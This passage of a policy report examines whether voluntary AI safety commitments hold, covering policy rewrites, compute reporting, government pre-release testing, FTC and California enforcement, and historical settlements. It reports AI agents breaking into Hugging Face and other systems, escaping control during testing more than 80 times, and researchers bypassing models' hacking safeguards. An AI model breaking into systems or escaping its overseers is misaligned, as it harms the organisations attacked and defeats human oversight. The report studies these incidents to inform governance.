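Rewriting is the most common form of exit, and none of these companies formally withdrew from anything. Anthropic accounts for four of the six rewritten entries, partly because it keeps the most detailed public record of its changes. Rewriting is still the most common when each company is counted only once, since four rewrote their promises, two did not join and one let a deadline lapse. The count probably understates lapses, because a new version of a policy is easy to find, while a company can quietly stop running a test without publishing anything that shows the change.

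Some revisions also strengthened promises. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety pledges between September 2023 and July 2026. The version from late April 2026 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. A ban on all revisions would have blocked this change too.

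Anthropic can publish a new version of its safety policy on the day it takes effect, whereas most treaty members must give months of notice before they leave. Its board must approve the new version after consulting the trust. The company also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. But that reviewer, like any auditor or arbitrator who works from the current text, would find no breach once the company had rewritten the promise. Reports or judgments could restrain this kind of exit only if developers agreed that an old promise stays in force for some months after they replace it.

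## What developers report about compute and model tests

Outsiders have a better chance of checking a developer's computing power, or compute, than most other things it reports, because a developer cannot change how many chips it ran last year the way it can rewrite a safety policy. The US government required reports on compute for a time. But compute does not show whether a model is dangerous, and officials have since asked companies to hand over their models for testing.

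### Measuring compute

Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For one training run,

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. In estimates for two Chinese developers, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip.

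Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 of these chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 30 percent utilisation. The training would take 50,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 7,776,000, or about 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations. At 15 percent utilisation it would take 0.58 × 10²⁶, and at 35 percent 1.35 × 10²⁶. A rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would cover this one only if utilisation was above 26 percent. Someone who knew the number of chips and the dates would still need the developer's logs to tell whether the rule applied.

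The rule would also have to say how to count compute. Many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so a report has to state the precision. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and they often train a model further afterwards. A company that left out the experiments and the later training could report a much smaller total without writing anything false.

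Compute is still easier to check than safety work. Large training runs need expensive chips from a few suppliers, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity. A safety test may leave only files on the company's own computers, and two honest teams can get different results because one tried harder to make the model misbehave. But a government can use a compute report only to decide which developers to ask about safety, since a careful company and a careless one could report the same amount of compute.

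### The federal reporting rule

Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report to the federal government. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training such models, or planning to, had to describe their training, how they protected the model weights and how the models did in adversarial safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

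In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rules. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*), ending the duty to report after less than fifteen months.

Few models would have crossed the main threshold in that time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model above even 10²⁵ operations, and had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The government therefore dropped its rule shortly before models of that size were likely to become common. A fixed threshold would also have covered more developers as compute grew, unless officials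 kept raising it. The EU's AI Act still attaches duties to models above 10²⁵ operations.

### What companies went on disclosing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores what developers publish about their main models on a 100-point scale. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average then fell to 40, and that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

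The fall cannot all be attributed to the end of the federal rule. That rule required reports to the government, not to the public, and the index covers many other subjects. The 2025 edition also added harder questions about data and monitoring, and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some of the earlier rise also came from a change in method, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information instead of only searching for it themselves. The index does show that without a legal duty, most developers chose not to publish much about their compute.

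Companies' scores varied widely around the average. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the top group scored around 75, the middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they made their models, including the data, labour and compute involved.

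Business customers can ask a supplier for such details and buy elsewhere if it refuses, so this fits the finding from other industries that disclosure improves when the audience can respond. A simpler explanation may be that a company that isn't racing to build the most capable model gives away less by revealing how it trained one.

A report can also go out of date when a provider changes a model after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose such changes. The average score was 44.4 percent of the possible points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points (62.2 percent), and Meta scored lowest, with 8. Customers of a low-scoring provider may have trouble finding out whether the model they use today is the one in the published test results. Google's critics had the same difficulty with its Deep Think update in February 2026.

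### Checking a compute report from outside

Outsiders have some evidence about companies' compute beyond what the companies say. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute available to five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*), adding to its earlier data on who buys and owns AI chips. Epoch AI also tracks the construction of large data centres, using evidence that includes permits (*Impact Report 2025*). Outsiders can use each kind of evidence to catch some false reports.

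| Evidence | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips a company could have | Companies rent, resell and smuggle chips, and some design their own |
| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips are running at a site | Training a model and serving customers can use similar amounts of power |
| Satellite images and building permits | When a data centre opens and how large it is | They do not show who uses the chips inside, or for what |
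| Cloud providers' records | How many hours of chip time a customer rented | They are confidential, and a developer can use several providers or its own data centres |

A site's electricity use is a fairly simple check on the number of chips a developer reports. If each of the 50,000 chips in the earlier example uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 70 megawatts. A developer that reported only 10,000 chips there would have to explain why the site was drawing five times as much power as those chips need.

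But a developer that wanted to avoid a rule would probably admit to having the chips and lie about how it used them. It could report 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations instead of the true 1.15 × 10²⁶ by claiming that about 30 percent of its chips had been used to answer customers' questions during those 90 days. Chip sales, satellite images and power bills would be consistent with that claim. Outside evidence sets an upper limit on how much training a company could have done, so it is much more useful for detecting overreporting than underreporting.

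Worldwide totals leave even more room for an unreported training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. To catch a run on the remaining compute, an inspector would need records from inside the data centres, and companies have little reason to share them voluntarily.

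### Answers to the OECD

The G7 countries tried a broader kind of report. In October 2023 they agreed on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for it. Organisations answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

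Twenty organisations filed in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese technology and telecoms companies, and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not file. As with the White House commitments, the companies that already published the most were well represented.

Most of the questions are open-ended, so one company can describe its testing over several pages and another in a paragraph, and neither has to give a figure that readers could compare. The framework also relies on organisations to keep their answers current. A company that files once and never updates its answers has let its commitment lapse, but the old answers remain as evidence that it took part.

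### Testing before release

Besides asking developers for reports, the US government tests models itself through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

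Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that developers often give the testers versions with reduced safeguards or none. Officials can then see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do, and they no longer have to trust the company's own account of its test results. The testing has a fragile basis, however, because as of May Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing. The administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary.

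Trump added a second route on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that test, though CAISI also examines biological risks. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

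Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of its contents. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to fix any problems testers find.

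The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company could avoid the 30-day review by publishing its model's weights, although nobody can recall a model after that. Few developers would give away their most valuable product for that reason. But a developer already planning an open release would have no duty under the framework to let the government examine the model first.

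Secrecy also makes the tests less useful for holding parties to a shared commitment. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a published hacking benchmark might help attackers. But if a government test found that one company's safeguards were weak, its rivals might never know, so they could not use the result to decide whether to keep their own commitments.

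### How the government has used its access

The most forceful intervention came outside the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

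The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to find and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

This was a settlement in the sense of a negotiated end to a dispute. Anthropic had specific duties, and the department could do it serious harm if it neglected them. The White House Accord lacks both features. But the government's legal position was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and that one of Anthropic's customers had already sued to overturn the order.

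Other developers soon accepted similar limits without receiving a public order. On 26 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that OpenAI had first released the model to about 20 partners approved by Washington. The wider release followed on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company thought optimal. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

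In these cases, government access changed when companies released models and to whom, but the cases do not show how much safer the models became. Forlini also reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. A test before release cannot cover everything a model may do after release or while its developer is still using it internally.

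### Why more companies took part

By late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that the administration was pushing Meta to join. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta sent staff to the August meeting on the framework and signed the White House Accord in September, but neither step obliged it to hand over a model.

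Companies could lose a lot by refusing to take part, even though the law did not punish refusal. In June, a law firm warned on Mondaq that the scheme might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. TechTarget suggested that participation might be an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts.

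A calculation with invented numbers shows when such a risk is enough. Suppose a new model earns $20 million a day, and a developer that refuses a review might face restrictions that take the model off the market for 60 days, costing it $1.2 billion. Suppose also that each day of review delays the release by a day, and that the developer permanently loses that day's revenue.

| Length of review | Cost of the delay | Chance of restrictions at which joining pays |
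|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $280 million | Above 23 percent |
| 30 days | $600 million | Above 50 percent |
| 90 days | $1.8 billion | Never |

The table shows the three review periods that were under discussion. A draft of the order allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days in the final order would usually cost a company less than the table shows, because it can finish its own tests during the review and some customers will wait. The government made it cheaper to take part by shortening the review, and the episode with Anthropic probably made refusal look riskier.

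That episode can explain only so much, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May, before the letter to Anthropic. They may still have felt some pressure. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the day before the May announcement, the press reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. Anthropic had been part of the voluntary testing since 2024, so membership did not protect it from export controls. A company could reasonably have concluded that it needed good relations with officials in general, and that testing was one way to maintain them.

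Companies also had reasons to want the tests. Government experts know things about cyberattacks and weapons that developers do not, and a developer that takes part can help choose the partners that get early access. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that rigorous testing was essential to building trust in advanced systems. Chayes and Chayes would expect such motives to matter, and the motives may have been enough to persuade a company to take part if it already planned to run similar tests.

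Developers also submit models voluntarily to Britain's AI Security Institute, but the British government has much less power over American developers. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their latest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official described this as standing policy. Earlier that month, Mythos 5.1 had become the first model Anthropic released without letting the institute test it first, although Anthropic had given American organisations access.

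The British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost access entirely. But its access became less reliable while the American government's grew, even though both governments offered expert testing and neither could fine a company for refusing. Companies that took part mainly for the benefit of the tests would have had good reason to keep both arrangements. Concern about letting such models leave the United States may explain some of the difference. Still, the difference suggests that developers take a testing arrangement more seriously when the government running it can also keep their products off the market.

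## Whether settlements hold when no one can force payment

Few parties that win a dispute have as much power over the loser as the Commerce Department had over Anthropic in June 2026. Bankers and governments have still designed settlements that losers usually obey, some backed by a court and some not.

| Settlement | Who judges | What a party owes | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Clearing House, from the 1850s | A committee of member bankers | Its net balance each day, and extra security on request | Suspension or expulsion |
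| World Trade Organization | A panel and, until 2019, an appeals body | A change of policy | The winner may raise tariffs against it |
| US tobacco settlement, 1998 | State courts and arbitrators | Yearly payments and limits on advertising | A court can order it to comply |
| Federal Trade Commission consent order | The commission, then a federal court | Changes in conduct and regular reports | Fines for each violation |
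| OpenAI's agreement with California, 2025 | A San Francisco court | Safety oversight, meetings and notice of certain changes | The court decides; the agreement sets no fine |

### Bankers who settled every day

New York's banks used to send messengers to one another every morning to collect on checks. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) describes the clearing house that replaced these rounds. Clerks from all the member banks met to exchange checks and work out one net sum for each bank to pay or receive by three o'clock. If bank A owed B $100,000, B owed C $90,000 and C owed A $80,000, then A paid in $20,000 and B and C received $10,000 each. Settling the three debts separately would have moved $270,000.

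Daily settlement also kept debts from building up, so a bank rarely owed its fellow members more than one day's balance. This mattered because, in the law merchant model, a debtor pays only if staying in good standing is worth more than the debt. One day's balance could still be large, so members watched each other closely, and the clearing house could examine any member's books and demand more security. According to a 1903 account that Gorton and Tallman quote, a bank that had to withdraw because it refused to change its practices might as well have closed, since everyone would know why it had left.

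Members also published their average loans, deposits and reserves every week. State law already required this, but the clearing house could test the figures against its own records of the checks passing between banks.

The committee kept its examinations secret and sometimes told the public something different from what it told the bank. In November 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, it examined the bank and announced in the newspapers that the bank was "entirely sound". Five days later, it privately warned the bank's officers that many of their assets were weak, that their loans to themselves were improper and that disaster would follow unless they changed their ways. The committee's members were bankers who would have suffered from a run, so they had a motive to calm depositors first.

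In a panic, expelling a weak bank could have started a run on the next weakest, so the clearing house stopped publishing figures for individual banks from 22 September to 8 December 1873. It also let members settle with loan certificates instead of cash. A bank handed over collateral and usually received certificates for 75 percent of its value. The other members had to accept these certificates as payment, earned 6 percent interest on those they held, and shared any losses.

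Member banks lost nothing on the certificates, and few banks failed after the panics. But in 1873, 1893 and 1907 the banks also stopped paying out cash to depositors, breaking their promise to them while still settling with each other. A panel run by AI developers might likewise settle disputes among its members without doing much for the public. If several companies' models had the same dangerous flaw, the panel would be tempted to hide which company was in the worst position.

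Even member banks supported each other only up to a point. Moen and Tallman (2013), in *Close but not a Central Bank*, note that the banks pooled their cash reserves in 1873 but later abandoned the practice, probably because strong banks did not want to subsidise weak ones without compensation. Using records of individual banks' borrowing, they also found little sign of a coordinated effort in the severe panics. Some large banks took out many certificates and others took none.

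### Trade disputes and the missing judges

A government that loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) has to change the offending policy, but it does not have to pay for the harm already done. *Not So Member-Driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces this approach to officials of the earlier trade agreement in the 1950s and 1960s. A government can therefore break a rule, defend itself for several years, lose, and owe nothing for those years if it then complies.

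Governments still complied with most rulings. Davey's *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement* cites a compliance rate of 83 percent for the first ten years and adds that several of the ten cases then outstanding were later resolved. VoxEU counted 36 requests for permission to retaliate against governments that had lost and not complied, 32 of them for extra tariffs. But Vidigal finds that governments seldom use this permission and want it mainly as a threat, to obtain compliance or a better settlement. Froese finds that results were mixed when governments did retaliate.

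Retaliatory tariffs are a limited threat because they raise prices for the retaliating country's own consumers, and a small country's tariffs may hardly affect a large one. Compliance is probably also high because governments want to keep using the procedure against others. They would lose this reason to accept rulings they dislike if the procedure stopped working.

The WTO lost its ability to decide appeals in December 2019. Appointing judges to its Appellate Body required every member's agreement, and the United States blocked all new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. As terms expired, the body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case. A government that lost before a panel could then appeal "into the void", which kept the ruling from taking effect because no one could decide the appeal. The United States had disabled the appeals system for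 every member without leaving the WTO or defying a particular ruling.

Some WTO members built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which participants agree to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators. Wolters Kluwer's *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* dates it to 30 April 2020. Zhou reported in *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system* that the United States, Britain, Japan and India were not among the first participants. Japan and Britain joined later. The arrangement covered 58 WTO members and 59.5 percent of world trade when Vietnam joined, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*.

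The MPIA, the substitute for the WTO's appeals body, has attracted governments with serious trade disputes, including China and the European Union. But it does not bind the United States, which disabled the original body and was still missing from the participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). In 2022, all WTO members promised to hold talks aimed at restoring the full system by 2024, but they missed that date.

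AI developers that set up a panel could avoid this weakness by letting an outside body fill vacancies if the members did not agree in time. Otherwise, any signatory that expected to lose could stop the panel from working, which would damage its reputation less than disobeying the panel would.

### Cigarette makers and their cheaper rivals

Courts could enforce the tobacco settlement, so its main difficulty was with companies that had not signed. In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, the four largest makers settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, keep paying after that, and stop using billboards, cartoon characters and other forms of advertising. Smaller companies could also join.

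The payments rise with the number of cigarettes a company sells, so they work much like a tax on each pack. The big companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on signing, which passed the cost to smokers. A company outside the settlement could charge less and take their customers. The states anticipated this and passed laws requiring outsiders to put a similar amount into a locked escrow account, which a state could draw on if it later sued them and won.

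The next table uses round, invented figures. Making and selling a pack costs every company $1.60, and the settlement payment is 40 cents.

| Company | Payment or deposit per pack | Cash it needs per pack |
|---|---|---|
| Participant in the settlement | 40 cents | $2.00 |
| Outsider with no escrow law | 0 | $1.60 |
| Outsider with an escrow law | 40 cents | $2.00 |
| Outsider selling in one small state, after a refund | 0.8 cents | About $1.61 |

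The last row shows a mistake in the original laws, which refunded any part of the deposit above what the state would have received if the outsider had joined. A state entitled to 2 percent of the national payments would have received only 0.8 cents of the 40 cents, so an outsider that sold all its cigarettes there got 39.2 cents back. States later amended their laws to end these refunds.

Even without refunds, a deposit costs less than a payment because the outsider collects interest on the money and gets back whatever remains after 25 years. If the fund earns 4 percent and the outsider could earn 10 percent elsewhere, a 40-cent deposit costs it about 22 cents. The escrow laws therefore removed only about half of the outsider's long-run advantage, although they removed all of its advantage in cash.

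States also had to keep enforcing their escrow laws. If participants lost enough of the market to outsiders because of the settlement, they could reduce their payments to any state that had not enforced its law diligently. This gave each state a financial reason to pursue outsiders, but disputes over enforcement were slow. Arbitrators did not decide until 2013 that six states had not been diligent enough in 2003.

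Cigarette makers could not have imposed these deposits on their rivals by themselves. The AI equivalent would be a law requiring developers outside an agreement to set aside money for accidents their models might cause. Legislators would have to set the amount, and existing developers would have an interest in making it high enough to keep newcomers out.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

AI companies' promises to the public can have legal force even if the companies never meant them as contracts. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that outside experts tested every model before release, and a bank bought access partly for that reason, skipping the tests could make the advertisement deceptive.

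This law works much better against developers that secretly break a commitment than against those that openly leave it. A developer that announces it will no longer use outside testers is not deceiving anyone who buys from it afterwards. Vague promises are also hard to enforce, because the commission would have to show what a reasonable customer took them to mean. And customers may not care about some safety promises, such as those about biological weapons.

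The commission usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive statement, but it can negotiate a consent order. The company typically admits nothing and accepts rules about its future conduct, often for 20 years. An order may require a safety programme, outside assessments and regular reports. Each violation of the order can bring a fine of more than $50,000, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. A company would owe about $5 million if the court counted one for each of 100 days, but $50 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers.

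Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012. In 2019 it paid a record $5 billion, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of violating that order. The case shows that a consent order can make a second breach expensive, but seven years of reporting to a regulator did not prevent one.

The commission has not reached this stage with any frontier developer over safety. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that this was the day after the White House Accord was signed. The inquiry followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In October both companies received demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic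 subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, these include marketing materials and records of incidents and safeguards. The commission would need both the marketing materials and the records to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of 4 November, it had not announced legal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson had said that the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own, which would make it harder for a developer to blame its model. Past FTC cases over computer security have produced billions of dollars in settlements, but Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* adds that such inquiries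 can end without action.

California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI over the most serious incident, the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while missing signs that its agents had already escaped. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has found. The spokesperson also said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the state wins, other developers will have to take their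 safety assurances more seriously.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. In The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The Hugging Face case supports both arguments, because the state acted, but four months after the attack.

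### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI already had a safety agreement with California when the state sued. In 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that makes profits but also has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, so the company needed them not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out what they obtained in return:

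- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of benefiting humanity and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. One more director had to be in the same position within a year.
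- The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company or in its mission.

OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, but it can end the California agreement only with the attorney general's written consent. Either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. The agreement is much harder to leave than any of the pledges to the White House.

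The agreement still has gaps. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The attorney general must be notified of major changes and keeps his other legal powers, but the agreement does not let him veto those changes. It also sets no penalty for a breach, so nobody knows what the consequences would be.

The committee has used its power at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. OpenAI also appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for the second director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine members of the nonprofit's board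 also sit on the company's board.

The requirement to ignore profits is harder to check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI may have broken the agreement if concern about delays influenced that advice, but may not have if the staff only misjudged the danger. Outsiders do not know which happened, or whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

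### Settlements that are hard to monitor

Corporate law has long had this problem. American courts and regulators often treat a company more leniently if it has an "effective" compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) argued that there was little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that many were for show. They can reassure customers and reduce legal liability without changing what employees do. Companies and their lawyers also help decide what the rules mean in practice, after negotiations end and most outsiders have stopped paying attention.

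OpenAI's committee and the internal teams promised in the Accord are structures of this kind, so their existence does not prove that models are safer. However, Krawiec's evidence does not show that such structures are always useless. A committee that has delayed a release is not purely cosmetic, although the public cannot judge how much the delay mattered without knowing the reasons for it.

Garrett (2007), in *United States v. Goliath*, found that independent monitors did not publish their reports on large companies that prosecutors had spared from criminal charges in exchange for reforms. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, closed its private tax practice and accepted a monitor for three years under such an agreement. In most cases, outsiders could read the original agreement but could not find out how the company had carried it out. The Justice Department also did not appear to be assessing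 which reforms worked.

Prosecutors also had trouble making their threat believable, because charging a company that broke its agreement might destroy the firm and harm thousands of innocent employees. Like the law merchant's penalties, theirs had an upper limit, in this case because a punishment too severe to use does not deter much. Garrett suggested giving prosecutors milder penalties for partial failures.

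California has a similar problem because it depends on its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 agreement includes praise for OpenAI's jobs and tax payments. The attorney general sued anyway, so the state's dependence did not make enforcement impossible. But he asked for money and changes in conduct, which are easier to demand of a major employer than closure.

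### Whether liability makes developers promise less

A developer that may have to pay for a broken promise has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's two safety documents, which Not For Private Gain compared, offer some evidence of this. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary. OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet California and European rules, and California can penalise the company for breaking that framework.

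| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The last difference matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Fear of penalties may explain the weaker text, but OpenAI may also have written the second document to satisfy particular laws and included only what those laws required. OpenAI did not withdraw the first document, and in 2026 it paused some work on its Astra model as the model approached a critical level of hacking ability.

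A weaker promise may not guarantee compliance either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, contends that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but released its latest models without them. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

Penalties may lead to fewer promises, but they can also make the remaining ones more informative. Suppose a pledge to test every model brings a developer $30 million in extra business, and breaking it leads to a $500 million penalty. A careful developer with a 2 percent chance of failing expects to lose $10 million, so it makes the pledge. A careless one with a 10 percent chance expects to lose $50 million, so it does not. Without the penalty, both would make the pledge, and customers could not tell them apart. This works only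 if the wording is fixed, because a careless developer that could write its own pledge would choose words it could hardly break.

Companies accept firmer wording when the other party can give them something they want. OpenAI needed two states to allow its restructuring, the cigarette makers wanted the states to drop their lawsuits, and Anthropic wanted its models back on sale. The White House offered nothing comparable in any of its requests for voluntary commitments, which probably helps explain why the AI companies kept the terms so loose.

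Liability may also discourage honest reporting. The FTC's investigation includes METR, the research group that OpenAI and Anthropic used to analyse incidents with their agents. A company that brings in such a group now has to consider that investigators may later ask for the group's findings. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, though OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

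Regulators can ease this conflict by being more lenient with companies that report failures promptly, which Garrett describes as standard practice among prosecutors and agencies. Krawiec's objection suggests that regulators should be lenient when a company discloses the incident and fixes the cause, not merely when it has a compliance team.

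## What can make leaving costly

OpenAI cannot leave its agreement with California at will, because the state already had power over the charity that controls the company. Parties to a voluntary commitment usually start without such power. They have to tie the commitment to something else that each member wants and the others can withhold if it leaves. As Barrett's model showed, they also need a penalty they would be willing to impose, ideally one that does them little harm or even benefits them.

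### Trade restrictions

Governments built trade penalties for non-members into the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's text of the trade rules, required members to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. They could not subsidise exports of equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals.

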